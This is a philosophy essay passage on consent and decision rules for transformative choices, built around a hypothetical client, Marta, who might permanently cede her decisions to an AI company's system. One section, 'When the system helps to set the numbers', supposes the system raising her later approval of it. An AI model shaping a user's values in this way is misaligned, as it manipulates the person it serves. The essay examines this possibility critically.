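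Sakr (2025), in *Can unpredictability undermine consent?*, relies on this gap between philosophical and legal demands. Joona Räsänen argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that abortion can be transformative and that consent to it may therefore be less stable than people assume. Sakr replies that the law requires doctors to disclose material clinical risks and reasonable alternatives, and patients to choose voluntarily, but does not require patients to have insight into their future selves. If it did, almost no major medical decision would be lawful. Sakr adds that continuing a pregnancy is at least as unpredictable as ending one, so it would be arbitrary to treat unpredictability as a problem only for consent to abortion.

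This second point is strong in the case of abortion, because a pregnant woman will face an unpredictable future whatever she chooses. It is weaker in the case of Marta's company, since she can decline the offer and carry on as before. The law does not require foresight, and although this doesn't show that it shouldn't, it does put the burden of argument on those who want a stricter standard. Sakr would rather support patients through the uncertainty with unbiased information, counselling that does not steer them, and protection from coercion.

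### Psychedelics and the choices that come afterwards

In *Are Psychedelic Experiences Transformative?*, Kious, Peterson and McGuire (2024) find only limited evidence for the argument's premise that psychedelic experiences are transformative in Paul's sense. They suggest that these experiences may be no more transformative than common medical experiences to which patients clearly can consent. They think informed consent is possible even if psychedelic experiences are transformative, though doctors should adapt the consent process to what is unusual about the drugs.

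Caporuscio (2026), in *The trip is not the transformation*, gives a more specific reason for optimism. Some people report new values after a psychedelic session but return to their old behaviour within weeks. In a study of people who attended retreats to take ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew, friends and family did not observe the inner transformation that the participants reported. Caporuscio thinks that the drug gives people a sudden view of another way to live, and that they change only if they then act on it, sober, day after day. *Transient or transformative?* (2026), the article which that piece summarises, calls this a two-step process and argues that it makes informed consent somewhat less demanding, because the patient does not have to approve in advance of everything she may become if she will help decide it.

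If Caporuscio is right, patients are in a much better position than Marta, because her contract would take away the later decisions through which a patient accepts or rejects a change. The argument could support consent to a short trial of the system, after which Marta would go home and think about it, but not consent to an arrangement under which she never again makes the important choices.

The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argues that people have a right to discover for themselves who they will become, and that they can do so only by making transformative choices. He concludes that others have a duty not to interfere with these choices, although weightier considerations can override it. This would explain why ignorance of who they will become should not disqualify people from choosing.

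Even if Marta's friends should leave her to make up her own mind, it doesn't follow that her consent is valid or that the company may do whatever she agrees to. The duty should also apply to the company, which would be interfering if it told her that she was going to love her new life. In the town's case, the duty gives residents a reason for caution, because those who vote yes would be making a transformative choice for their neighbours as well as for themselves.

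### False belief and acknowledged ignorance

Arnon Keren and Ori Lev think that bioethicists have lumped together false belief and acknowledged ignorance, which affect consent quite differently. Suppose that one patient wrongly believes that a new drug cannot affect his reactions, while another knows that nobody has tested whether it does. The second patient can avoid driving for a week, or refuse the drug because he drives for a living. The first cannot guard against the risk, because he does not believe there is one. So false belief can undermine consent in a way that acknowledged ignorance does not.

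The distinction had a practical use in 2020, when scientists were considering deliberately infecting volunteers with the coronavirus to test vaccines. In *Finding a vaccine against the novel coronavirus*, Steel, Buchak and Eyal (2020) argued that the remaining uncertainties, including which young people were most at risk, were no reason to wait. In *Uncertainty, error and informed consent to challenge trials of COVID-19 vaccines*, Keren and Lev (2020) replied that this defence misjudged how different forms of ignorance affect consent. They wanted decision-makers to consider how likely the volunteers' consent was to be valid. On their view, this depends partly on what the volunteers believe, which organisers can find out by asking.

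Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, is stricter. He discusses an example of Dougherty's in which Candace asks Courtney to store some antique skis. The skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would never store a dictator's property. If Candace knows this and keeps quiet, Courtney's consent is plainly defective. Taylor thinks it also fails if neither of them knows the skis were Stalin's. Candace is blameless in that case, but Courtney still has not agreed to store Stalin's skis. In Taylor's view, consent depends on the facts, and it fails if some feature of what happens would have been a deal-breaker for the person consenting.

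This seems to count against Marta's consent, because her future life may contain several deal-breakers. But suppose Candace had said, "I have no idea who owned these," and Courtney had taken the skis anyway. It would be odd for Courtney to insist later that she had never consented. Taylor says that people consent to roughly what they have in mind, and Courtney had in mind a pair of skis with an unknown past. So disclosing the ignorance can make a difference even on his account.

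Disclosure works only if the person takes it in, though. The company could tell Marta that the system may change her in ways nobody can foresee, and she could nod and still assume that she would notice if she became unhappy. A general warning does little to correct a specific false belief. Everybody knows that they are sometimes wrong, and if that knowledge were enough to make consent valid, no mistake would ever invalidate it. The company would have to bring up the assumptions that clients tend to make, such as that a relative could step in if things went badly, and check that Marta was no longer relying on them.

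### Tissue stored for research nobody has planned

Hospitals and research institutes already ask people to agree to things nobody can foresee. A biobank stores blood or tissue for years, and nobody knows when the donor agrees what scientists will want to do with it. Under *broad consent*, the donor permits future research of a general kind without hearing about each study. *What do international ethics guidelines say* lists what researchers should tell participants, including the possible research uses of specimens and whether anyone may develop commercial products from them.

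American rules for federally funded research allow broad consent for specimens that can be traced to a donor. Researchers must describe the types of research they may carry out. If they do not plan to tell donors about particular studies, they must say so and add that donors might have refused some of these studies if asked. This is almost exactly what Villiger means by disclosed ignorance. An ethics board may also have to confirm that a later study falls within what donors agreed to. If someone refused broad consent, the board cannot waive the need for consent afterwards.

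Even this modest arrangement can go wrong. From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon, who believed they were helping with diabetes research. The consent form was much broader. Scientists also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins, and the findings on origins contradicted the Havasupai's own account. In 2010 the university agreed to pay 41 members $700,000 and return the remaining samples. The problem was more that the donors misunderstood what they had permitted than that the future was unknown.

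Participants' understanding is patchy even when researchers take care to inform them. In a study that Millum and Bromwich discuss, Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt asked a panel of experts which facts a biobank donor must understand for consent to be valid. The panel agreed on a list, then learned that a third of potential donors had not understood everything on it, even after reviewing the material and retaking a test. For several items, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to turn away donors who had not understood them. Millum and Bromwich think these experts were right to be reluctant, because the donors understood what they were permitting and were unlikely to come to much harm.

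Broad consent is acceptable in large part because the stakes are low. The research is also done on a stored sample, which leaves the donor's judgement intact. If she hears about a study that appals her, she can complain to somebody outside the laboratory. Marta would be giving a far broader permission over far more important things, and nobody independent would check how the system used it.

### Whether a blameless doctor is enough

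Villiger considers a patient who badly wants to know what her changed life would feel like, but her doctor cannot tell her. Since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, the doctor has not failed in any duty, and Villiger concludes that the patient can still consent.

The principle that "ought implies can" shows that the doctor is not at fault, but whether the doctor did everything possible is separate from whether the patient agreed, as Taylor's example of the blameless Candace suggests. A surgeon is not at fault for being unable to explain an operation to an unconscious patient, but the patient still has not consented. If the surgeon may operate, it is because the patient will die otherwise.

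Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer would resist this. They treat consent as a fair transaction, in which the person asking may go ahead if he has treated the other party fairly and reasonably believes that she has agreed. Blamelessness therefore counts for much more on their account. But the account seems better at explaining when someone can be excused for acting than whether the other person has given up a right. If Marta misheard the offer through nobody's fault and said yes, the company could reasonably start work, but it would have to stop once it learned of the mistake.

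So Villiger's conclusion has to rest on his claim that understanding the possibility of an unforeseeable change is enough. Millum and Bromwich's reasoning supports that claim fairly well. They also consider, but reject, using "ought implies can" to limit what a participant must understand to what he *could* understand. Suppose an acquaintance of the volunteer in the drug trial has just read an unpublished study that reveals risk C. The volunteer could now learn about C, but it is hard to believe that his consent to the honest researcher is invalid because he has not spoken to his acquaintance.

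### What carries over to AI developers

Much of the duty to disclose also applies outside medicine, because it does not depend on being a doctor. Anyone who gets consent by hiding something relevant has taken control of the other person's decision. If the company's records show that clients gradually stop seeing their friends, but it tells Marta only that nobody can foresee how she will change, it is in the same position as the secretive researcher, and its statement about ignorance is part of the deception.

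However, one of Millum and Bromwich's conditions is weaker in commerce. It requires whoever asks for consent to disclose what the other person would reasonably expect to be told, and people expect less candour from a company than from a surgeon. Millum and Bromwich complain that medical consent forms look like the terms and conditions that people accept without reading. An AI developer's consent form may well be a set of terms and conditions, so Marta could be shown a warning about irreducible ignorance and never take it in.

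Medicine relies heavily on professional duties that do not carry over so easily to AI developers. Millum and Bromwich imagine a researcher who has not read the journals and so does not know about a serious risk. They do not think this makes the participant's consent invalid, because she cannot control his decision with information she lacks. She has instead neglected her duty to keep up with her field. If an AI developer has no such duty, this result is troubling, because the developer could have less to disclose by not studying what happens to its clients, and their consent would still be valid. The disclosure view therefore seems to need a further requirement that companies investigate before they ask for consent, and ignorance they could have removed should not count as irreducible.

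The company also has a financial interest in describing what it doesn't know as unknowable. It profits if Marta signs, and a sentence admitting that some effects can't be known costs almost nothing compared with years of research. Doctors have interests too, and some make money from the treatments they recommend, but they answer to a regulator for their advice. Someone other than the company should probably judge which of Marta's questions really have no answer.

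The lack of earlier patients matters less than it might seem, since someone has to be the first to take any new drug. But researchers usually start with laboratory and animal studies and small doses, and an ethics committee reviews the plan. Millum and Bromwich add that the duty to make sure participants understand becomes much more stringent in first-in-human studies. A developer could copy some of these precautions by starting with a few decisions and a short contract. But it has no obvious way to test permanence on a small scale, and effects that appear only after decades would still be unknown when the first lasting contracts began.

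Even if Marta's consent is valid, it may cover less than the company hopes. A patient who lets a nurse draw blood has permitted a small sample from the arm, and Millum and Bromwich point out that a nurse who took two pints could not defend herself by repeating the patient's words. The listener's ordinary expectations limit what the words permit. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) give the similar example of a voice actor who records material for a system that will narrate audiobooks. The same model could later imitate the actor making political endorsements or giving financial advice. They conclude that informed consent becomes impossible when nobody can foresee what a system will produce. It seems more accurate to say that the actor validly consented, but only to audiobooks.

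Marta's contract has no stated purpose that could limit it in this way, but she presumably had in mind something like sensible management of her money and health. If the system moved her to another country because it predicted that she would live longer there, it would be doubtful whether she had agreed to that. Under the contract, only the system could decide whether her consent covered the move.

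## Decision rules that weigh the present self against the later self

Marta's consent could be valid even if signing is a mistake. Several philosophers think that ordinary decision theory, with some changes, can help a person in her position choose well. If they are right, this also matters for consent, because Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon worried that a patient considering a transformative treatment cannot use the facts to decide when his values may change. A workable rule for choosing under changing values would let him use them.

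### Knowing that something is good without knowing what it is like

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, distinguish what an experience is like from how valuable it is. They describe a closet at a funfair, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a mystery box. Entry is free, and the experience inside is so rare that almost no one who goes in has had it before. Thousands have tried it, and all of them greatly valued it. A newcomer has no idea what the experience is like, but she has excellent evidence that it is worth having, so it would be rational to go in. The case resembles Harman's box, but they use it to defend decision theory. Calculating expected utility requires a value for each outcome, and a person can assign that value without knowing what the outcome is like.

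Besides testimony, behaviour can be evidence of whether an experience is good. A dog that dives after a ball and wags its tail is plainly having a good time, although no human knows what it is like to be a dog. People can also reason from similar experiences. Someone who has always hated anchovies and soy sauce can expect to dislike Vegemite, because it is intensely salty and savoury too.

Dougherty and colleagues also think that Paul's original argument proves too much. Accepting an invitation to a first date carries a small chance of eventually becoming a parent. If nobody can assign a value to parenthood beforehand, and a rational decision requires a value for every possible outcome, then nobody can rationally decide about the date either. The same problem would affect almost any decision, since almost any might lead to some new experience. Paul later concentrated on high-stakes choices,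 in which testimony conflicts and core preferences may change. Dougherty and colleagues agree that these are hard, but blame problems decision theorists already knew about, such as poor evidence and shifting preferences.

To illustrate poor evidence, they borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger takes three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. No exact probability that the next thing will be toothpaste seems right, and some philosophers conclude that you should hold a range of probabilities. If Marta has only a few clients' reports to go on, she may be in a similar position. A range of probabilities usually produces a range of expected values, and if the value of her present life falls inside that range, comparing expected values does not settle what she should do.

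The closet also differs from Marta's contract in that its customers presumably come out with the values they took in, so they judge the experience by standards that a newcomer may well share. Marta's predecessors would be judging by values that the system had helped to form. Dougherty and colleagues accept that this is a real difficulty for standard decision theory.

### When the present is bad enough

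Someone whose present life is bad enough may not need to know much about the alternative to choose it rationally. McKinnon (2015) argues in *Trans*formative Experiences* that gender transition can be a rational choice even though it is transformative. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the argument, many trans people suffer severe depression before they transition and are at risk of suicide. They may not know exactly what life after transition will be like, but they know that carrying on as they are is terrible.

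*A rational route to transformative decisions* develops this into a more general approach. A person can use facts that hold for any experience to infer at least the rough shape of the range of values that an unfamiliar outcome could have. Together with knowledge of the familiar alternative, this can be enough for a rational choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lives range in value from 0 to 100 and that a person's present life is worth 5. A one-in-ten chance of a life worth more than 50 would then justify choosing the new life, even if every other outcome were worth nothing. The same approach can also justify keeping the present life. If it were worth 90, she would need to be very confident about the new one before leaving it, and the paper argues that staying childfree can be rational too.

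McKinnon's argument fits the patient with mouth cancer well, since he or she would probably have died without surgery. It does not fit Marta, who is tired of paperwork and nervous about her savings. Her present life is somewhere in the middle of the range, where knowing the present does little to settle the choice. Even if she were desperate, the argument only compares the leap with carrying on as before. It gives her no reason to prefer a permanent contract to hiring a bookkeeper or finding a company that lets clients cancel. Similarly, a town with a bankrupt council would have good reason to change how it is governed, but it would need a further reason to make the change irreversible.

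### Adding up the selves

Richard Pettigrew, who struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, has worked out the most detailed rule for choosing when one's values will change. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that a person should treat the decision as a group would, with her past, present and future selves as the members. The value of an action *a* is

V(*a*) = Σ P(*s* given *a*) × [α₁U₁(*a*, *s*) + α₂U₂(*a*, *s*) + …]

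This differs from the ordinary expected utility sum in two ways. Each state *s* specifies what the person values at each time as well as how the world turns out, and a weighted average replaces the single utility. Each U is the utility function of one self, and each α is that self's weight. The weights in a state add up to 1.

The probabilities come from the present self alone. Pettigrew argues that all of a person's selves want their beliefs to be true, so none can complain if the one deciding uses the best evidence she has. But the selves do not all want the same things from life, so one whose values were ignored would have a complaint.

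In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri must choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She currently values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. If she joins the police, she will come to value that job at 10, whereas if she goes into conservation, her values will stay the same. If only her present and later selves count, she should join the police when her later self gets more than 2/7 of the total weight.

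Marta's choice has the same form. The following numbers are illustrative and are based on the assumption that her values will not change if she refuses and will change in a known way if she signs.

| | Value to present self | Value to the later self who would then exist |
|---|---|---|
| Keep control | 60 | 60 |
| Cede control | 20 | 90 |

Let *w* be the later self's weight, so that the present self's weight is 1 − *w*. Keeping control scores 60 whatever the weights are. Ceding control scores

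20(1 − *w*) + 90*w* = 20 + 70*w*

which is more than 60 only if *w* is greater than 4/7, or about 57%. The Marta who had ceded control might think her old life worth only 5, but that figure plays no part in the sum. If she refuses, the person who would have held that opinion never exists.

Orthodox decision theory amounts to setting *w* at 0, and on that rule Marta should refuse. Yoaav Isaacs, one of the critics Villiger surveys, thinks transformative choices are no problem for the orthodox theory because it only ever needed current preferences. Anyone who thinks the later self should count for something has to say how much. The philosopher Meghan Sullivan argues against discounting the distant future merely because it is distant. If Marta expected five more years with roughly her present values and then twenty with the new ones, and counted every year equally, *w* would be 4/5 and she should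 sign. But she might instead give a later self less weight the less it resembled her, so that the more the system was going to change her, the less she would care that the changed person liked it. Both ways of setting the weights seem defensible, and they give opposite answers.

### Putting two selves on one scale

The example also assumed that 60 and 90 are on the same scale. Pettigrew describes the usual way to assign such numbers, which comes from Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A person's worst outcome gets the value 0 and her best outcome gets 100. If Marta thinks that keeping control is exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of her best outcome and a 40% chance of her worst, then she values it at 60. The same method would produce numbers for her later self, but the endpoints are arbitrary, and a scale from 0 to 50 would represent the later self's preferences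 equally well. Pettigrew compares averaging two selves without a common scale to calculating the Earth's mean temperature from Celsius readings in one hemisphere and Fahrenheit readings in the other.

Suppose that the right way to compare the two selves is to halve the later one's scale. Her 90 becomes 45, and ceding control now scores

20(1 − *w*) + 45*w* = 20 + 25*w*

Even if the later self had all the weight, this would come to only 45. No weighting makes ceding control the better choice, although neither self's preferences have changed.

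Moving the zero of the later self's scale also changes the threshold. If every value on her original scale were 20 points lower, her 90 would be 70 and the threshold would rise from 4/7 to 4/5. In an ordinary group decision, such a shift would not change how the options rank, because the same people exist whichever option the group takes, so moving one member's zero changes every option's score equally. But the self who has ceded control exists in only one of Marta's two futures, so the shift changes only one score. Pettigrew therefore needs the selves to share both a zero and a unit.

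He considers several ways of getting them to do so and rejects most. One is to stipulate that everyone's worst outcome is equally bad and everyone's best outcome equally good. But then a man who kept imagining more horrible tortures would raise the value of his lemon ice cream, which is absurd. The economist John Harsanyi suggested that a person can compare lives by imagining being first one person and then another. Marta would then have to imagine being her later self, which Paul says people cannot do in these cases.

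Pettigrew thinks that we can't match the two selves' scales by finding something that both value equally. Aneri may like chocolate ice cream as much as she ever did, but she always eats it as a police officer or as a conservation officer. How good she thinks the whole situation is depends on which job she has, and her values about the jobs have changed.

Pettigrew settles on what he calls the *matching intervals* solution, in which people compare differences in value. Suppose that after some years Marta judges that she values life under the system more than she used to, and that the increase is as large as the gap her old self saw between two other outcomes, which she then valued at 85 and 15. The increase is therefore 70, and since she used to value life under the system at 20, she now values it at 90 on her old scale. A second such judgement, about a different outcome, would fix both the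 zero and the unit. He thinks it is reasonable to expect people to be able to make such comparisons.

People do seem to compare the strength of their present and past preferences. A parent might say that her love of family holidays has grown by about as much as she used to prefer concerts to housework. But the people best placed to make these judgements have already changed, and Marta has to decide before she changes. She could rely on the judgements of earlier clients if they accurately remember how much their old lives mattered to them, but this is difficult for people who may have lost the habit of weighing one thing against another for themselves.

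### When the system helps to set the numbers

So far the later self's 90 has been a fact for Marta to discover. But a system that arranges most of her life could also influence what she comes to value. Bales's account of power over people's wants allows for this, though whether AI systems already do it is an empirical question. Suppose the system raises her later verdict from 90 to 100, on the original scale. Ceding control now scores 20 + 80*w*, and the threshold for *w* falls from 4/7 to 1/2. The later self's verdict can also exceed the top of the present self's scale. If the system could raise it to 180, the threshold would be 1/4.

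This seems backwards, because the better the system is at making people approve of it, the stronger the case for handing one's life to it, even if it does nothing else for them. A defender of the rule could give less weight to selves whose values were produced by manipulation, but would then need a separate account of which value changes are legitimate. That account is hard to give here, because a new parent's values also change through living with someone who has an interest in the outcome, and most people do not think the baby is manipulating its parents.

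### Are later selves other people?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections that Paul made to Pettigrew's rule in 2022. One is that it treats a person's future selves as third parties. Pettigrew openly compares a person to a group, calling himself "a corporate entity, a collective, an aggregate of different selves" in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a blog post about his book. Paul thinks that treating future selves this way leaves out what makes transformative choices difficult, because a prospective parent wants to know whether *she* should become a parent, not how to arbitrate between herself and a stranger.

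The comparison with a group need not be taken so literally. Somebody saving for retirement can balance what she wants now against what she will want at eighty without thinking of her older self as another person. Pettigrew's formula requires only that both sets of wishes count. Still, some people regard a sufficiently changed self as someone else. Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who stands to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will corrupt him. He asks his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if he loses his ideals. A rule that gave his later self a share in the decision would conflict with that request.

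The objection also has a consequence for consent that neither Paul nor Pettigrew seems to draw. If Marta's later self were a third party, Marta could not waive that person's claims by signing, any more than she could sign for her neighbour. If the later self is Marta, her signature counts, but it is less clear why the later self needs a separate place in the sum.

Paul also objects that the rule assumes comparisons between selves make sense, when there is evidence that they are hard to make. Some of this evidence comes from research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare. Pettigrew replies with the matching intervals solution, which was already in his book because R. A. Briggs had raised the problem in 2015. It shows how one could in principle put two selves on a common scale, but not that people accurately judge the size of the changes involved, which seems to be the weaker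 point. According to the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), Isaacs objects more radically that averaging different utility functions, as an earlier version of Pettigrew's approach does, is mathematically ill defined.

Briggs suggests a different approach, modelled on prudence. It gives priority to the preferences a person actually has at some time in her life over those she would have had if things had gone differently, but it does not favour her present preferences over her later ones. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, had defended a related idea, that how a life would have looked to you if you had never led it is irrelevant to what you ought to do. He discusses a man who knows that he will prefer being single if he marries and prefer being married if he stays single. On Bykvist's view, how attractive the single life would look to him as a married man does not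 count in favour of staying single. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* likewise judges a life by how the person feels about it while living it.

If Marta gives priority to her actual preferences and refuses, she need not worry about the contented client she might have become, and the company could not tell her that she owes it to that person to sign. But which preferences will be her actual ones depends on her choice. Before deciding, she still has to compare life under the system, as she would see it if she signed, with her present life, as she would go on seeing it if she refused. Briggs's approach therefore limits whose preferences count but still requires her to compare them. The encyclopedia entry that describes this approach reports wide agreement that some such comparison is necessary if future preferences are to matter.

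### Preparing for the worst

Marta might prefer a rule that does not require her to weigh anything, such as maximin, which compares only the worst outcome of each option. Maximin seems natural for a cautious person who is thinking of giving up control permanently, but a gambler who follows it never places a $100 bet, however good the odds, because she might lose the $100.

Maximin works for the gambler because she can list every outcome, which Marta cannot do. Marta can name some bad results of signing, such as being moved to a distant town against her wishes, but the contract might also have effects that nobody has thought of. The worst outcome of refusing is also unknown. She might, for example, make a ruinous investment or choose a treatment that leaves her in constant pain. If she cannot assign a value to the worst outcome of either option, she cannot use maximin to choose between them.

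She could fill the gap by supposing that the worst outcome of each option is as bad as a life can be. Then the options tie, even if one disaster is a thousand times more likely than the other, because maximin ignores probabilities. If she counts only the disasters she can name, her decision will depend on how bad a disaster she happens to imagine for each option. The town would have the same problem. Opponents of the change could describe a system that goes wrong and can't be switched off, and supporters could describe a future council that leads the town into ruin. Maximin can't settle which side has described the true worst case.

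A cautious person may still think refusing is safer, because Marta could correct her own mistakes but not the system's. That is a good reason, but its strength depends on how likely she is to notice and correct her mistakes in time, and maximin ignores probabilities. Maximin also doesn't specify whose ranking of outcomes to use. Marta might now consider losing the final say almost the worst thing that could happen to her, while her later self might hardly mind it.

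The International Encyclopedia of Ethics describes Jennifer Carr's suggestion that a person should treat an unknown subjective value as something she neither values nor disvalues. Marta would then ignore the unforeseeable experiences and decide on what she can foresee, including the comfort and the missing exit. This is workable, and it may be fair for a taste or a holiday, where there is no reason to expect surprises to be bad. It is harder to justify for a system with power over most of her life, because an unforeseen failure could do much more damage there than in a client's meal.

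Marcus Arvan proposes that people act only on principles that their present self and all of their possible future selves could rationally endorse together. He thinks that only moral principles of fairness pass this test. Some of Marta's possible future selves would be miserable under the system and would want to leave, so they seem unlikely to endorse a contract that forbids leaving.

### Which of the numbers exist

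The rules have different requirements, but a person using Pettigrew's rule would need everything in the following table except the last row, which is for maximin.

| What the rule needs | Marta | Her town |
|---|---|---|
| The value of carrying on as now | She knows this fairly well | Residents know it fairly well, but disagree |
| The value of the new life to those living it | Some clients' reports, none covering decades | No society has permanently ceded control and could report |
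| A weight for each self | Hers to set, with no agreed standard | Must also cover people not yet born |
| A common scale | Needs judgements from people who have changed | Needs these and comparisons between residents |
| A value for the worst case | Missing for both options | Missing for both options |

The second row is harder to fill because Pettigrew's rule also requires detailed descriptions of the outcomes. He accepts that the rule can give different verdicts on the same choice depending on how finely one describes the outcomes, so he proposes including everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. Aneri might manage this, because she can ask police officers what matters to them. Marta would have to list the concerns of a person nobody has met yet, and she would leave out the outcomes that Steele and Stefánsson put under "??".

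Research could narrow some of these gaps. Long trials with independent observers would improve the second row, and careful interviews with clients before and after a change might show whether their comparisons are consistent. But no trial could show what the weights should be, that is, how much Marta ought to care about the person she will become.

Marta needs fewer numbers to refuse the offer than to accept it. If she gives her present values most of the weight, she can refuse based on the first row and the terms of the contract. To accept, unless her life is already desperate, she needs a figure for how good the new life would be and a reason to trust it. At present, that figure would most likely come from the company, which has the clients' records and would be paid if she signed. Paul would have her ask instead whether she wants to discover what such a life is like, which she could answer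 without any figure from the company.

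## Choosing in order to find out, to aspire or to commit

Marta does not know how much she would value life under the system, but she knows whether she is curious about it. Paul thinks such curiosity can be enough for a rational choice. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, and Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, also hold that people can choose a new life well without first working out its value. Callard thinks they gradually learn to value that life, and Chang thinks they commit to it. All three want the choice to be the person's own as well as rational.

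### Making the choice one's own

Paul calls a choice authentic when a person makes it by imagining each outcome from the inside and deciding for herself what it is worth. Villiger explains that if Marta miraculously learned the exact value of her future life without imagining it, her choice would still not be authentic. Paul describes giving up authenticity as "unappealing in the extreme".

People seem to care about authenticity. In a study that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Oktar and Lombrozo gave participants stories in which deliberation favoured one option and intuition the other. In one story, the choice was between a partner who was a better match on paper and one you get on with better. Participants leaned strongly towards the second and thought that authenticity was at stake. But an intuition isn't always a good guide to what is one's own. Marta's, for example,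 might come from the company's advertising.

Chang holds that a choice can be just as much one's own when it relies on other people's reports. Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, could hear from an exact double that seeing red is fine and still decide not to risk it. This seems right, since people who take an accountant's advice about their savings have still made up their own minds. If so, Marta could also choose authentically by using Pettigrew's weighted sum, provided she had figures to put into it. The three accounts in this section are for people who don't have those figures.

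### Paul on discovery

Paul proposes that a prospective parent ask whether she wants to discover what life with a child is like and who she would become, rather than whether that life would be better. Paul calls this choosing for *revelation*. The discovery is worth something however the life turns out, so the parent can want it without predicting anything. Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, quotes Paul's remark that even choices that bring hardship "are not without revelation".

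The idea of choosing in order to find out is most convincing when someone would gain a new sense. Mike May lost his sight when he was very young and later broke several downhill skiing records. In 1999, after 43 years of blindness, he had an operation that partly restored his sight. Afterwards he had trouble identifying Coke cans in a shop, or looking at people while he talked to them. If he had the operation to find out what seeing was like, these difficulties do not show that he chose badly, because he did find out.

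Chang, who discusses May's case, thinks that anyone who chose sight in order to find out what it is like would have misunderstood the choice. In her view, the choice depended on what sight would add to his life, such as sharing a sunset with his wife. She finds it even odder to have a child in order to know what having one is like, since that reason leaves out the child's own interests. Paul could reply that people who choose out of self-interest leave them out too. But if curiosity has to be weighed against other considerations, the chooser again needs to know how much those considerations matter.

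Villiger reports a related criticism based on Paul's own argument. Paul holds that the unknown quality of an experience could be good or bad enough to outweigh everything the chooser knows. It could then outweigh the value of discovery too, and she has not explained why it wouldn't.

Curiosity also gives no way to rank two unknown futures. Suppose Marta could either sign the contract or emigrate to a country with a very different culture. She would discover something either way. She might happen to be more curious about one option, but Callard objects that Paul doesn't explain why one discovery would be worth more than another.

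To meet Paul's requirement, Marta would have to want to know what it is like to live without the final say, and accept that the answer might be dreadful. That would be a better reason for a trial than for a permanent contract. Once she had found out, her curiosity would give her no reason to stay, but the contract would still bind her. The company could rightly say that only a permanent arrangement can show her what permanence is like, but she would be giving up all her later choices for one discovery, which she might not make if her judgement weakened.

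Curiosity is a much weaker reason for a choice when other people bear the consequences. Taking a friend to an unfamiliar restaurant to see what she makes of it is fine, because she can leave. Parents would need a better reason to move abroad than curiosity about who their children would become. Much the same is true of a resident who votes yes to see how the town turns out, because the neighbours also have to live with the result.

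Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, grounds the right to make transformative choices in the value of making oneself, which suggests that each person has this right only over their own life. Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, argues for a right to refuse transformative experiences and so affirm the life one has already shaped. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (2025) objects that Akhlaghi offers too little argument to establish a new moral right, and sceptics might say the same of Silver. But residents who voted no hardly need a special right to complain that their neighbours changed their lives out of curiosity. A public could choose on Paul's grounds only if nearly everyone affected wanted to find out.

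### Callard on aspiration

On Callard's account, aspiring takes more than curiosity. She told Richard Marshall in an interview that a young adult who goes to Europe to "find herself" is not aspiring unless she is looking for something more specific. A better example is a student who doesn't yet love classical music but takes a music appreciation class because she wants to. Her reason is partly something she already cares about, such as a good grade, and partly whatever people who love the music see in it, which she can't yet fully grasp. She is embarrassed that grades matter to her and is trying to become someone who listens for other reasons.

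Callard calls such reasons *proleptic* because they anticipate a value the person only partly understands. *Aspiration* is the work of acquiring that value. In ambition, by contrast, people believe they already know what they will get from reaching their goal. Someone who wants to make a million dollars can just decide to pursue it, whereas the music student has to learn what she is pursuing. Callard thinks that becoming a parent often works in the same way as aspiration. Thomason (2019) explains in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"* that prospective parents fantasise about having children, spend time with other people's and try to learn what parenthood involves. By the time they say "let's go for it", they are already well into the process.

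This account has to solve a puzzle that Callard adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the student's new value follows from values she already has, she has not really changed. If it has no rational connection to them, the change does not seem to be her own doing. Callard answers that the later self sets the standard. The student tries to hear the music as that later listener would, and gets better at it by her own efforts. She need not have approved of the new value beforehand.

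Thomason doubts that people can always tell aspiring from pretending. Someone who takes up yoga may not know whether she is starting to feel relaxed or just telling herself so, especially if she thinks she ought to want to be healthy. Marta would find it even harder to tell if the system kept encouraging her. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects more harshly that Callard's aspirants don't actually want to do what they are doing and only respect it intellectually.

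It is harder to say whether anyone can aspire to decide *less*. The goal itself seems possible, since a novice in a religious order may spend years learning to value obedience. But she has to do the learning herself, by noticing when she resents an instruction and working out why. Callard accepts that parents, teachers and lovers can have transformative effects on people, but says that they "assist, rather than substitute for" the person's own activity.

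Marta could use the system as a teacher in this sense. She might hand over her bills, then her investments, and ask herself at each stage whether she was beginning to see what was good about living this way. If she signed the permanent contract on the first day, the system would make the decisions that might have taught her this. She might still end up content, but Callard would not count that as aspiration, because the system would have made her content.

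Perhaps Marta could cede control at the end of the process. Callard says that aspiration turns into ambition when someone fully grasps a value before achieving it. After some years, Marta might understand exactly why she wanted to stop deciding things, and then sign. But Callard's account does not settle whether she should want to give up control. Callard holds that people can aspire only to what is really good, so a would-be gangster is at most ambitious. Thomason thinks this rule may be too moralistic, and asks why the band Motörhead could not have aspired to be "the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world". Under Callard's rule, Marta was aspiring only if a life with so little control is good, which is the question in dispute.

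The town's residents would have to do the same work, probably over many years. Children and newcomers would have to start from the beginning, and the town might hand over control before they were ready.

### Chang on commitment

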